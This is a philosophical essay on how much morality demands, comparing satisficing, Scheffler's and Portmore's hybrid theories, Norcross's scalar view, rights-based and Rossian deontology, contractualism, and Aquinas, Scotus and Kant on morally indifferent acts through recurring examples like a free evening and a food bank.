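Exceptions have bad effects, and judging by outcomes includes counting them. But someone who knows that breaking the promise would do slightly more good may still ask why a consequentialist should care about the rule. Hooker answers that rule-consequentialists need not have an overriding commitment to maximizing the good. He recommends the theory because it fits and ties together the moral beliefs that people hold on reflection. This makes the view coherent, but it gives someone who starts from the view that only outcomes matter little reason to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

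### Outcomes that are good enough

Other consequentialists still assess acts directly but lower the standard. In the 1980s Michael Slote proposed a consequentialism modeled on what economists call "satisficing", which means settling on an option that is good enough without looking for the best. Suppose an outcome is good enough if it contains at least 5 units. On the free evening, volunteering (9) and seeing the film (6) are then both permitted, and idling (2) is wrong. Volunteering also becomes supererogatory, which no act can be under act-consequentialism.

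These verdicts depend on setting the threshold at 5. At 7 the film would be wrong, and at 2 nothing would be. Alastair Norcross, another contributor to West's guide, argues that any such line is arbitrary from a utilitarian point of view. Suppose that Smith and Jones each have a duty to give $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Only Smith's choice crosses the line between right and wrong, but that seems not to matter to a utilitarian. A utilitarian with time to persuade just one of them should talk to Jones, because a dollar more is at stake.

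The objection that the line is arbitrary is weaker than it looks. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and there are good reasons to have them. If people need some standard for what they may expect of each other, a rough line can be worth drawing even though acts just above and just below it differ little. But this defends the line as a useful rule, and Slote meant it as an account of what makes acts right.

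Mulgan raises a more serious objection about help that takes almost no effort. Achilles is locked in a room with a computer that shows the number of people living in poverty. Whatever number he types, that many people will escape poverty and the door will open. Every number is equally easy to type. Achilles types a large number, but one well below the total, and explains that he has done enough good for one day. If only the total good he has done counts, satisficing has to permit his choice. Slote could instead require an agent to do enough for each person affected, but with so many badly-off people in the world, the theory would then demand about as much as act-consequentialism.

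A variant of the evening example supports the same point. Suppose the cinema has a button that sends 8 units of food to the hungry, and the film-goer can press it on the way in without giving anything up. Seeing the film without pressing the button still produces 6 units, so a threshold of 5 permits it, but surely the film-goer should press the button.

Slote defended satisficing by appeal to reasons such as not needing any more. Mulgan replies that not needing more may be a reason to stop collecting benefits for oneself, but not needing more people to escape poverty is no reason to leave them there. People who say "she's done enough" usually mean that she has made enough effort. If two doctors are working in an overstretched emergency ward, the one who is exhausted may stop, but the one who is still fresh may not, even if she has treated twice as many patients. Norcross describes a version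 of satisficing that allows for this by letting the threshold vary with the sacrifice involved. A doctor need not risk death by travelling to an epidemic in a remote village, but would have to help if posting a box of tablets were enough. In such a theory, what is permitted depends on the agent's sacrifice and no longer on whether the outcome is good enough.

### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, focuses on what morality asks the agent to sacrifice. People care about their own projects out of all proportion to the projects' impartial value, and he thinks a reasonable morality may reflect this. He therefore proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits each person to give their own interests more weight than other people's, within limits.

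He rejects a cruder way of giving people room, which would require them to do the most good for half of their time and leave them free for the other half. That would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist could do anything at all, however cruel. His own proposal applies the same test at every moment. Let P be the act a person prefers and A an alternative with a better overall outcome. Let L be what others lose if the person does P instead of A, and C what the person loses by doing A instead of P. The person may do P unless there is some such A for which

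L > M × C

where M is the multiplier on the agent's own sacrifice. If M is 1, the theory requires the best act, as act-consequentialism does. The larger M is, the closer the theory comes to egoism.

Suppose M is 2. If the film-goer sees the film instead of volunteering, others lose 8 units, while volunteering would make the film-goer lose 5. Since 8 is less than 2 × 5, seeing the film is permissible. Others also lose 8 units if someone idles instead of volunteering, but the idler would lose only 1 by volunteering. Since 8 is more than 2 × 1, idling is wrong. Seeing the film would also be wrong if M were below 1.6. Achilles's choice is wrong whatever the value of M, because he would lose nothing by typing a higher number.

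The multiplier has to apply to the person's sacrifice, not to their level of well-being. Mulgan gives the example of two people who could each do more good by accepting a loss. One would fall from 100 units of well-being to 50, and the other from 200 to 190. If the theory weighted their levels of well-being, the second person would have the stronger excuse, despite being better off and losing much less.

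Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, questions what Scheffler's prerogative protects. Anyone who doesn't do the most good does something else that they prefer, so a permission to follow one's preferences would be no different from a general permission not to do the most good. He suggests that Scheffler must have in mind things a person much prefers. The multiplier has this effect, because a slight preference makes C small, so even a modest loss to others outweighs it.

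In Scheffler's theory, people are always allowed to produce the best outcome but are often not required to. A person who skips a film to volunteer does something supererogatory, because they were allowed to see the film. Scheffler calls the theory a hybrid because it includes permissions not to produce the best outcome but no constraints on producing it. It would therefore permit a surgeon to kill one healthy patient to save five.

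### Harming others for one's own benefit

The absence of constraints causes trouble even in everyday cases. Suppose that on the way to the cinema the person could take the food bank's cash box, gaining 5 units while others lose 8. These are the same figures as for seeing the film instead of volunteering, so if M is 2 the formula permits the theft as well. It still permits the theft if we compare it with volunteering, because the loss to others and the person's sacrifice both double.

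Kagan objected that Scheffler's multiplier M, like other appeals to cost, would also excuse harm. Any M large enough to let people keep $10,000 that could save a stranger's life, he argued, would also let them kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. The formula takes account of how much others lose but not whether the agent causes the loss.

Scheffler answers, in an essay added to the revised edition of his book, that Kagan treats a cost as only a sum of money. An inheritance obtained by murder comes with fear, self-loathing and the risk of prison, and most people would be better off without it. The same goes for the cash box. If shame and the danger of being caught reduce the thief's gain from 5 units to 3, then 8 is more than 2 × 3, and the theft is wrong. An obvious objection is that a thief without a conscience loses less and so has more freedom to steal. Scheffler replies that not all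 the penalties are psychological, and that a killer's lack of qualms doesn't show that the killing is in his interest. Even so, it is hard to accept that theft is wrong because of what it does to the thief.

He also argues that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be catastrophic for everyone else, whereas one in which they fail to spend large sums on saving strangers is merely bad. But his formula assesses single acts, and no single murder has the effects of a general practice. He suggests that a hybrid theory might assess rules instead, which would bring it closer to Hooker's.

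Scheffler's most direct reply is to amend the prerogative so that people may favour their own interests only if they do not harm others. This gives the right verdict on both the cash box and the uncle. But he needs a reason for the amendment that wouldn't also forbid harming one person to prevent greater harm to others, since that would bring back the constraints he finds paradoxical. One candidate is that prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm. If some less-than-best acts are to be permissible, this is a reason to exclude the harmful ones, but it is no reason to forbid harm that produces the best outcome. Scheffler claims only that such reasons could exist, which is enough to make the amended theory consistent. But the argument for the prerogative was the importance of a person's own projects, and that doesn't explain why stealing for those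 projects is worse than neglecting others for them.

### Portmore's two rankings

In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore ranks outcomes twice. One ranking reflects only the moral reasons for preferring an outcome, and the other reflects all reasons, including those from the agent's own good. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. In a simple version, the moral ranking counts only benefits to others, and the overall ranking counts everyone's benefits but gives the agent's own double weight.

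On the free evening, volunteering scores 8 on the moral ranking and 10 on the overall one (2 × 1 + 8). The film scores 0 and 12, and idling scores 0 and 4. Volunteering ranks above the film morally but not overall, so both are permissible. It ranks above idling on both rankings, so idling is wrong.

Scheffler's formula gives the same verdicts, because doubling the agent's good in the overall ranking is arithmetically the same as setting M at 2. The theories differ when an alternative would be better for the agent and no better for anyone else. The table adds two such cases, one in which the food bank is closed and one in which it has so many helpers that another volunteer would bring others only 4 units.

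| Options | Act-consequentialism permits | Satisficing (threshold 5) permits | Scheffler (M = 2) permits | Portmore (own good doubled) permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering, film or idling | Volunteering | Volunteering, film | Volunteering, film | Volunteering, film |
| Food bank closed: film or idling | Film | Film | Film | Film, idling |
| Many helpers: volunteering, film or idling | Film | Volunteering, film | Film | Volunteering, film |

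When the food bank is closed, Scheffler's formula, taken literally, forbids idling, because the film has the better outcome and the person would lose nothing by choosing it. Portmore's test leaves the choice to prudence, much as Mill would, because the film is no better for others. When there are many helpers, Scheffler's formula forbids a person to give up 5 units so that others can have 4, unless the wish to help is itself one of the projects that the prerogative protects, but Portmore's test allows this sacrifice. Portmore's test seems to fit ordinary opinion better in both cases, since people usually think it is not wrong to neglect their own good or to give up more than others gain.

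Portmore also answers Kagan's challenge to find an account of reasons that lets people either make a sacrifice or refuse it. On Portmore's view, a person's own enjoyment can make it permissible to refuse, but it isn't a moral reason and so can never make refusing a duty. Volunteering is supererogatory because the moral reasons favour it over another permissible act. Portmore argues that enjoyment can make refusing permissible because morality cannot require people to do what they lack sufficient reason to do, all things considered. He thinks it would be unfair to blame them for following the better reasons.

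One weakness of this view is that seeing the film scores 12 overall and volunteering only 10, so the volunteer seems to act against the balance of reasons, and admirable conduct looks irrational. Portmore recognises that he has to explain how both choices can be rational, and a precise numerical ranking makes that harder. The simple version also permits stealing the cash box, which scores 14 overall if the thief then sees the film. To forbid the theft, Portmore can let the rankings depend on who does the harm, so that each person has special reason to prefer outcomes in which they do not steal. This departs further from traditional consequentialism than anything in Scheffler, because people no longer all share one ranking of outcomes.

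### Ranking acts without requiring any

Norcross thinks consequentialists should not ask the question that all these theories try to answer. How much good an act does is a matter of degree, so he thinks its moral assessment should be too. On his scalar view, volunteering is 3 units better than the film and 7 better than idling, and these comparisons complete the moral assessment. None of the three is required, forbidden or even permitted, because he thinks morality doesn't make demands.

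He argues that the line between the best act and the rest is arbitrary, as is the line between acts that are good enough and those that aren't. People attach great importance to the difference between first and second place in a race, but they also give medals to the top three, and they could have drawn the line elsewhere. He accepts that there is a natural line between good and bad states of affairs, which depends on whether the lives in them are on balance better or worse than having no experience at all, but he thinks even this line has no special weight. Suppose one god is choosing between a world of value +1 and a world of value −1, while another is choosing between +1 and +1 billion. If you could advise only one of them, you should advise the second, even though only the first god's choice is between a good world and a bad one.

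The scalar view gives morality a very wide scope but no stringency. It treats the choice between the film and the food bank as a moral matter, because there is more moral reason to volunteer, but it doesn't require the person to do so. On this view no act is supererogatory, because there are no duties to go beyond. The view does keep the idea behind supererogation, that some acts are far better than others and that nobody has to perform them.

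The drawback is that the view treats murder the same way. Killing the uncle is much worse than leaving him alone, and there are strong reasons not to do it and to stop others from doing it, but it isn't forbidden. A scalar utilitarian can support laws against murder and blaming murderers, because both have good results. Someone who thinks that murder is wrong in a further sense, and that this wrongness justifies the laws, will find the view incomplete.

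Norcross expects the objection that a theory without duties is hardly a moral theory. He replies that utilitarians who try to match their opponents' account of duty give those opponents an advantage. Deontologists care about whether an act is a lie, a killing or a broken promise, and those properties do not usually come in degrees. Keeping a promise differs sharply from breaking it, however similar the results, so a deontologist has a natural place to draw the line between what is required and what is not.

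## The case that morality is a limited set of duties and prohibitions

If lying, theft and promise-breaking are wrong because of the kinds of act they are, then an act of some other kind may break no duty, whatever its effects. People who think that morality is limited accept that every act changes the world, but deny that every change matters morally. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines someone who has promised to return a book to a friend and sends it by post. The sender has mailed a parcel, returned the book to its owner, and given some postal workers a few moments' employment. Ross thinks the act is right only because the friend gets what the sender promised, and that the postal workers' employment has no bearing on whether it is right.

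### Why freedom needs both constraints and permissions

A theory can prohibit certain acts and still require people to do as much good as they can within those limits, as Ross's does. Under such a theory, the person with the free evening still has to volunteer at the food bank. To make seeing the film permissible, the theory has to include a permission not to do the most good.

A person's evening is their own only if they have no duty to give it up and other people have a duty not to take it. Scheffler's original theory meets only the first condition, because it includes a permission, the agent-centred prerogative, but no constraints. Under this theory, a person may spend the evening at a film, but an organiser who is short of helpers may drag them out of the cinema if that does more good than harm.

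Philosophers distinguish liberty-rights from claim-rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* uses the example of scratching your nose. You have a liberty-right to do it if you have no duty not to, and a claim-right if other people have a duty not to interfere. An ordinary right combines the two. People can also change which duties apply by giving up either one. A boxer gives up the claim not to be hit on the nose, and someone who promises to help at the food bank gives up the liberty to spend that evening at the cinema.

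The main attraction of a region of life protected from moral demands is that it makes a person's life their own. Act-consequentialism permits watching a film only when that is the best available use of the evening. Inside a protected region, people may watch one simply because they feel like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontology lists room for family, friends and personal projects among the advantages of deontological theories, provided that the theory has no strong duty of general beneficence or puts a cap on it. Most of the difficulties for the narrow view come from this condition.

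Limited duties can also be definite. The rule "Don't take the cash box" specifies exactly what not to do, and a witness can say whether someone did it. Prohibitions of this sort also don't compete with one another. A person can respect everyone's rights at once, even while asleep, but an evening spent helping one person can't be spent helping another. So people can demand that everybody obey a prohibition without first settling whose turn it is or how much is enough.

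How definite a duty is matters most when people back their demands with force. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, holds that any legitimacy in the state's power to coerce people who haven't consented comes from the moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. It would be unreasonable to punish someone for neglecting a duty to do an unspecified amount of good for unspecified people, but such a duty may still exist. Parents ought to be attentive to their children, though nobody could write down exactly what that involves. Definiteness is a good reason to limit what people may force on each other, but a weaker reason to limit what they ought to do.

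### Nozick and Narveson on rights

The American philosopher Robert Nozick held one of the narrowest views of the scope of morality. In his theory, people have rights against killing, assault, theft and fraud, and these rights exist before any government or contract. They are all negative, meaning they forbid certain ways of treating people but never entitle anyone to help. People are therefore free to do anything that violates nobody's rights, as long as they fulfill duties they have taken on themselves, such as promises.

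Nozick notes that people accept a little pain now to prevent more pain later, as when they go to the dentist. He asks why we should not similarly impose a burden on one person when others would benefit more, and answers that no larger person exists who bears the burden and enjoys the benefit: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick points out that a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a larger person. They can hold that it is rational to reduce overall costs, and that going to the dentist is just the case in which all the costs fall on one person. To block this, Nozick has to insist that gains and losses balance only within a life. The article also separates two conclusions that he treats as one: that nobody has to make sacrifices whenever others would gain more, and that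 nobody may impose such sacrifices. The first is a permission and the second is a constraint, so together they would give people the protected region they want. But the constraint needs its own argument, because you might do no wrong in forcing me to make a sacrifice that I have no duty to make.

Refusing to weigh one person's losses against another's also has troubling implications. The encyclopedia's article on deontology discusses theorists who answer the puzzles about constraints by denying that harms to different people add up. On this view, a bystander has no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Worse, the bystander has no reason not to turn a trolley away from one person and towards five.

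Libertarians have a separate argument against a right to be helped. Suppose Ann has a strong duty to feed the hungry and can feed the most people by forcing Ben and Carl to work for her. Her duty then seems to require using Ben and Carl in a way that violates their rights. This argument is weaker than it seems, because Ann's duty might extend only to her own time and money.

Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, drew a similar boundary using a different argument in *The Libertarian Idea* (1988). He asks which rules everyone would benefit from accepting, given what each person already cares about. Everyone gains from a rule against interference, because they benefit more from other people's restraint than they lose by restraining themselves. But under a compulsory duty to feed strangers, the well-off could expect to give more than they got back. Narveson therefore regards feeding the hungry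 as charity, which is admirable but may not be forced on anyone. One worry is that this approach would poorly protect infants and severely disabled people, because they have little to offer in such a bargain.

Neither philosopher thinks that morality consists only of rights, though both are easy to misread that way. Sanchez (2011), in *A Postscript on Nozick*, quotes a passage from Nozick's last book, *Invariances* (2001), which divides ethics into levels. Nozick holds that only the level of respect for others should be compulsory in every society. The further levels, which include helping and caring for people, are "matters of personal choice or personal ideal". Sanchez takes all the levels to belong to morality, so a state that taxes the rich to feed the poor may be enforcing a real ethical obligation, even though it should not enforce it. On this reading, the libertarian list settles what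 people may force each other to do, but not what else they ought to do.

### Ross and the duty of beneficence

Ross offers a longer list of duties. Some arise from a person's own earlier acts, such as making a promise or injuring someone, and some from favours received. The others are duties of justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He calls these prima facie duties, meaning features of an act that would each settle what one must do if nothing else morally important were involved. They therefore work like pro tanto reasons.

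Ross thinks Moore leaves out most of what connects people to each other. On Moore's account, my neighbour matters to me only as a possible beneficiary of my actions. But my neighbour may also be my creditor, my friend, my child or someone I have made a promise to, and Ross thinks each of these relations creates its own duty. Suppose two men are dying alone together, and one has made the other a promise that he can still keep. Nobody will ever know if he breaks it, so breaking it can't weaken public trust in promises, but Ross thinks he still has a duty to keep it.

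Most of Ross's duties arise only from particular events, such as making a promise, hurting somebody or accepting a favour. Beneficence is different because it rests only on there being "other beings in the world whose condition we can make better", and there always are. This explains his rule that people must do as much good as they can when no other duty stands in the way.

Under that rule, someone with a free evening and no promises to keep has to volunteer. If the food bank is closed, Ross's view would favour the film over idling, because he thinks it is right to get pleasure for oneself when no more pressing duty stands in the way. He finds the question very difficult, though, because people are not ordinarily aware of any duty to enjoy themselves. Ross also holds that every act is prima facie right in some respects and prima facie wrong in others, since almost any act does some good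 to one person and some harm to another. The duty of beneficence therefore makes the effects that seemed irrelevant when the sender posted the book morally relevant.

A deontologist can keep most of Ross's list but limit the duty to help others. In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling defend a theory much like Ross's, but they think there is a point, perhaps hard to locate, at which a person has done all that duty requires to help strangers. This gives the shopper and the film-goer their freedom back, although it is still unclear whether many small duties to help add up to a large one. The limit also needs a justification. The natural one is that people may give special weight to their own lives, but Ross's list does not include that permission.

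Beneficence isn't the only duty that can become more demanding. In *Against Moderate Morality*, Berkey (2012) sets it aside and begins with justice. Many people who think ordinary well-off lives are permissible also think everyone should have a sufficient minimum share of resources. If existing injustice creates obligations to end it, as he argues, then well-off people owe far more than they usually suppose. A theory with a short list of duties can still leave people little free time if one of those duties is to help make an unjust society just.

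### Scanlon and Wallace on what people owe each other

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon starts with a general test rather than a list of duties. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the objections individuals could make to it with those they could make to the alternatives. A principle that let people walk past a drowning child would fail, because the child's objection to it is far stronger than a passer-by's objection to getting wet. People could also seriously object to a principle that took away every free evening, because living by it would be a great burden.

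On a contractualist view, how much morality leaves optional depends on which objections to proposed principles succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontology notes that contractualist theories don't automatically lead to deontology. The economist John Harsanyi argued that parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism. Scanlon's own principles include a duty to prevent something very bad when one can do so at slight or moderate cost, so he holds that helping strangers is sometimes required.

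Scanlon says explicitly that his account covers only one part of morality. He observes that people often call idleness and wastefulness immoral even when they harm nobody and breach no duty to anyone. He thinks the word "moral" covers several things that people care about for different reasons, and that what we owe to each other is the part concerned with right and wrong between people.

R. Jay Wallace, in *The Moral Nexus* (2019), takes the idea of owing more literally. On his view, every moral requirement is owed by one person to another, who has a claim to the act and is wronged if it isn't done. If the film-goer had promised to help at the food bank, the organiser would have a claim on the evening and could resent their absence, but without the promise the organiser may be disappointed and has no claim. McNaughton and Rawling similarly say that a friend you betray has a moral complaint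 against you that nobody else has.

On Wallace's account, we can test where the boundary lies by asking to whom an act is owed. Ross had already considered the word "claim", which H. A. Prichard suggested as a name for prima facie duties, and rejected it partly because a claim involves two people. He thought that people have a duty to improve their own characters, and that it would be artificial to say that one's character has a claim on oneself. The test is also hard to apply to large-scale need. If thousands of people are hungry and a volunteer could feed twenty, it isn't clear which of them the film-goer has wronged. The duty to help strangers seems to apply only in emergencies if none of them has a claim, and it leaves very few evenings free if they all do.

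The table applies the four views to the same acts.

| Act | Nozick and Narveson | Ross | Scanlon | Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a child to drown when rescue is easy | Violates no right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the child has a claim to help |
| Seeing a film when the food bank needs helpers | Violates no right | Wrong if volunteering would do more good and no special duty applies | Permissible if people could reasonably reject a rule against it | Permissible if nobody has a claim on the evening |
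| Letting your own food rot when nobody needs it | Violates no right | Wrong only if you could have done some good with it | Wrongs nobody, but may be a failing of another sort | Wrongs nobody |

### Good acts that are not duties

If duties are limited, the acts outside them can't all be morally alike. Urmson's "Saints and Heroes" (1958), the source of the soldier on the grenade, also describes a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. The doctor may feel bound to go, but nobody could reproach the doctors who stayed at home. Urmson concluded that morality has a lower realm of duties and a higher realm of ideals. Rules can express the duties, and people can demand them of one another, because they are the minimum needed for living together.

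A defender of the narrow view needs a category for acts that are morally good but beyond duty. The traditional categories of duty, wrong and permissible cannot adequately describe the doctor's decision to volunteer. Calling it a duty would abandon the limits that the narrow view places on duty, while calling it merely permissible would make it morally equivalent to choosing wine instead of beer.

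Pybus's *Saints and Heroes*, a 1982 reply to Urmson's paper of the same title, denies that any acts are morally good but beyond duty. One of Urmson's examples is a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-stricken city. Pybus thinks that anyone who sincerely praises the doctor on moral grounds must believe that people ought to be like that. In her view, everyone should have the doctor's courage and use it where their own lives call for it, but not everyone should go to the city, since that would leave the rest of the world without doctors. An agoraphobic person who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may be as brave as Urmson's soldier who throws himself on a grenade. She accuses Urmson of missing morality's "pervasiveness in life", since a person could be morally required to do something at any time.

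Pybus is right that cowardice is a poor excuse for neglecting one's duty, but that shows only that people need enough courage to do what morality requires, not how much it requires. Her other argument treats an ideal as a demand. Someone can admire the doctor, think that they themselves have good reason to become braver, and still deny that anyone could hold them to account for staying at home. Darwall's distinction between what moral reasons recommend and what people are answerable for makes this position consistent. As for pervasiveness, the narrow view allows that a duty may arise at any moment. A film-goer who comes across a car accident on the way to the cinema has to stop, but on most evenings they have no such duty.

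### Whether deontologists care only about rules

Few deontologists ask only whether someone has broken a rule, though critics sometimes picture them this way. Ross thought it right to miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. *Deontology*, an essay by McNaughton and Rawling that overlaps with the one of the same title already mentioned, states that people have a duty to do good, though most deontologists regard the duty as limited.

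McNaughton and Rawling go further and agree with consequentialists that people have reason to act only when acting will do some good. They add that who benefits also matters, because a friend has a stronger claim than a stranger. They are even inclined to reject constraints, the part of deontology that most resembles a list of rules, because they find constraints harder to justify than special obligations and permissions. Other deontologists, called particularists, doubt that morality consists of principles. They think a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another. A promise usually gives you a reason to keep it, but a promise to carry out a contract killing seems to give you none.

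Deontologists who accept reasons to do good can hardly deny Kagan's point that morality has some bearing on every free evening. They can still claim that only a limited range of acts is required or forbidden.

### Coldness and waste

A man might pay his debts, keep his promises and harm nobody, yet feel nothing when a colleague is bereaved and phone his lonely father every Sunday without affection. He might also buy far more food than he can eat and let it rot. Someone who thinks morality is a short list of duties seems to have no grounds for criticizing him.

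Some coldness does break duties. Our friends can expect loyalty and support, and we may owe our parents gratitude. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to withhold, out of mere indifference, information that would save someone a great deal of effort. If the man stopped phoning his father, or if hungry people could have had the food, most deontologists could find a duty he had neglected.

Defenders can reply that the man's remaining failings, the loveless phone calls and the waste of food that nobody needed, are of another kind. Ross holds that we have duties to do certain things but never to do them from certain motives, because people can't summon a motive at will. A son who phones out of habit has done the right act but lacks moral goodness, which for Ross depends on motive. Waste that affects nobody may show that a person is greedy or careless, or doesn't value things properly.

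P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* gives another reason to keep such failings separate from duty. Strawson describes a region of the ethical, made up of evaluations that can govern people's most important choices, and suggests that morality may be only part of it. This region contains conflicting ideals. One person may admire thrift and another lavish hospitality, and nobody can live fully by both. It would be unreasonable to require everyone to follow either ideal, though people can still fall short of one.

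Defenders of this view do better to say that a lifetime of coldness towards one's father is a moral failing, and may be a grave one, but isn't a breach of duty. It would be absurd to call it a lapse of taste. It differs from a breach of duty in what other people can do about it. A creditor can demand his money and a court can take it. The father can be hurt and friends can drift away, but nobody can exact affection. This doesn't make the failing less important, since such coldness may be more serious than a petty theft, even though the theft breaks a duty.

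It is harder to defend a man who has decided never to help anyone than one who sometimes refuses. Kant condemned the principle of never helping, although he did not think that every refusal to help was wrong.

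## Why some rule-based theories judge every deliberate action

Deliberate acts have purposes, so a theory that judges purposes can judge all of them, even those that break no promise, harm nobody and do no measurable good. Kant, for example, objects to the policy of a man who has decided never to help anyone, not to the harm that any one refusal does. In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas used a similar idea in *Summa Theologiae* to argue that no deliberate act is morally neutral.

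### Aquinas on kinds of act and particular acts

Aquinas judges an act by what kind of act it is, its circumstances and the end the person intends. For him, an act can be good even if another would have done more good, so he isn't a consequentialist. He isn't a deontologist in the modern sense either, because he thinks right conduct serves the ends reason sets for human beings.

Some kinds of act are good, such as giving to the needy, some are bad, such as stealing, and some are neither. Aquinas's examples of neutral kinds are picking up a straw from the ground and walking in the fields, since nothing in those descriptions agrees or conflicts with reason. But a particular walk need not be neutral. Aquinas compares this to skin colour, which being human doesn't determine, though every person's skin has some colour. Similarly, each walk has features that the word "walk" leaves out, including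 the walker's reason for taking it.

Aquinas holds that the function of reason is to direct conduct towards proper ends. A deliberate act comes from reason, so if it serves a proper end, it accords with reason and is good. If it doesn't, it fails to do what acts of reason should do, and Aquinas thinks this alone makes it bad. Walking in the fields is therefore good when done to recover from a hard week and bad when done to spy on a neighbour.

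The argument doesn't apply to things people do without deliberating. Aquinas says that a man who absent-mindedly strokes his beard or shifts his foot isn't performing a moral act. Whether an act falls within morality therefore doesn't depend on its importance. Deliberately choosing a wine is a moral act, however trivial the choice, but absent-mindedly drumming on the shop counter isn't.

Aquinas cites Gregory the Great's warning about idle words, for which the Gospel says people must answer on the day of judgement. But he also counts resting and feeding the body as good ends, provided the person directs their bodily life as a whole towards virtue. A glass of wine with dinner can easily meet that condition, but buying far more food than one can eat and letting it rot probably can't. Aquinas considers the objection that a spendthrift isn't evil because he hurts only himself, and replies that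 "evil" in his sense covers everything contrary to right reason, including conduct that harms no one else. Scanlon, by contrast, places such waste outside what people owe to each other.

An act can be good without being required. If beer and wine would suit the meal equally well, buying either is a good act on Aquinas's view, but the choice between them is morally indifferent. So Aquinas can judge every deliberate act and still leave people a great deal of freedom.

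### Scotus and acts that are neither good nor bad

The last step in the argument is doubtful. An act that serves no proper end lacks something that would have made it good, but it may have nothing that makes it bad. Bonaventure and John Duns Scotus, both Franciscans, held that a particular deliberate act can be indifferent. The *Catholic Encyclopedia*'s article on indifferent acts, published online by New Advent, reports this but notes that Bonaventure was speaking directly only of merit, meaning what earns a reward from God. His view doesn't contradict Aquinas's, because a person can act well without earning such a reward.

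Scotus treats moral goodness and merit separately. According to the blog Lex Christianorum (2011), he thinks that an act can be morally good and "supernaturally indifferent". An act has merit only if the person is in a state of grace and acts out of charity and for God's sake. Scotus distinguishes three ways in which an act can relate to God. The relation is actual if the person has God in mind while acting. It is virtual if an earlier intention still guides the act, as when someone sets out on a pilgrimage for God's sake and then thinks about other things along the way. It is merely habitual if the person loves God but that love plays no part in the act. The virtual case also matters outside theology, since it shows how a purpose can guide what a person does without occupying their thoughts, as with Scheffler's unreflective shopper.

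The followers of Scotus and Aquinas also disagreed about moral goodness. For the Scotists, an act is morally good only if the person directs it to a positively good end. Someone who eats, drinks or plays a game without such an end does nothing good but violates no standard, so the act is indifferent. Most Thomists thought an act is good if its end isn't bad and the person stays within reasonable bounds, which is a generous reading of Aquinas on proper ends. A third group of theologians agreed with the Scotists about what goodness requires but concluded that every deliberate act that falls short of it is bad.

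Suppose someone drinks a glass of wine only because it tastes nice. Thomists would call this act good, Scotists indifferent, and the third group bad. Thomists and Scotists both permit it, so they disagree only about how much it takes for an act to count as good. Only the third view makes a practical difference, because it condemns most innocent pleasures.

### Kant's test for maxims

Kant's theory covers as much conduct as Aquinas's, but it does so by judging the principles people act on. *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797) defines a maxim as a rule a person adopts for how they will in fact act. Kant also holds that every free act has an end. Every free act therefore has a maxim that joins what the person does to their reason for doing it. His supreme principle is to act only on a maxim that could also be valid as a universal law, and any maxim that fails this test is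 contrary to morality.

To apply the test, a person imagines everyone acting on the same maxim. A maxim can fail in two ways. If everyone borrowed money on promises they didn't intend to keep, nobody would believe such promises, so the person can't coherently conceive of that maxim as a universal law. A world in which nobody helped others is conceivable, but Kant argues that no one can rationally will it, because everyone will sometimes need help.

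A shopper might act on the maxim "When I want a drink with dinner, and beer and wine both agree with me, I'll buy whichever I fancy." Everyone could act on that maxim, and nobody would have any reason to object, so it passes the test. The test applies to this purchase just as it does to the false promise, but here it shows only that the action is permissible.

The test doesn't compare outcomes, so the shopper doesn't have to show that buying wine does more good than buying beer or buying nothing. Kant also says that the good or bad results of doing one's duty count neither for nor against a person.

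### Beer, wine and the morally intermediate

Kant thinks some deliberate actions are morally indifferent, even if every maxim faces the test. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the introduction to his Doctrine of Virtue (1797), he mocks the "fantastically virtuous" man who "strews all his steps with duties, as with traps" and won't accept that it is indifferent whether he drinks beer or wine when both agree with him. Kant thinks an ethics built on such fussiness would be a tyranny. In lecture notes quoted in Galvin's *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (2025), he similarly says that it would be "a cruel restriction" if a command or prohibition lay behind every action, and that what one eats is surely indifferent.

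Four years before the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant seemed to side with the fussy man. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, he says that ethics should avoid, "so long as it is possible", accepting anything morally intermediate, in actions or in people's characters, because maxims would otherwise lose their precision and stability. He notes that people use "rigorist" as a reproach for those who think this way, but he considers it praise.

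Kant's reason comes from his account of freedom. A desire moves a free person only if they make acting on it part of their maxim. The moral law is also a motive, and everyone feels it. So if the law applies to an act and a person doesn't follow it, they must have adopted a contrary motive. Kant puts this in algebra. Let *a* stand for good. In a being with no moral motive, the absence of good would be 0. But human beings have a moral motive of strength *a*, so when their will fails to agree with the law, something of value −*a* must be opposing it. He concludes that a person's disposition is never neutral.

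In a note, Kant adds that a morally indifferent act would be one that resulted from natural laws alone. It would not be "a morally significant fact at all", and nothing would command, forbid or even permit it. This doesn't match his *General Introduction*, where he says that an act is merely allowed if nothing commands or forbids it, and that people call such acts morally indifferent. He then asks whether there are any such acts, and whether people would need a special "permissive law" to be free to do them. *Kant on Permissive Law*, a recent study, argues that permissive laws instead allow, under certain conditions, acts that would otherwise be forbidden. On that account, buying wine needs no permissive law, because nothing forbids it.

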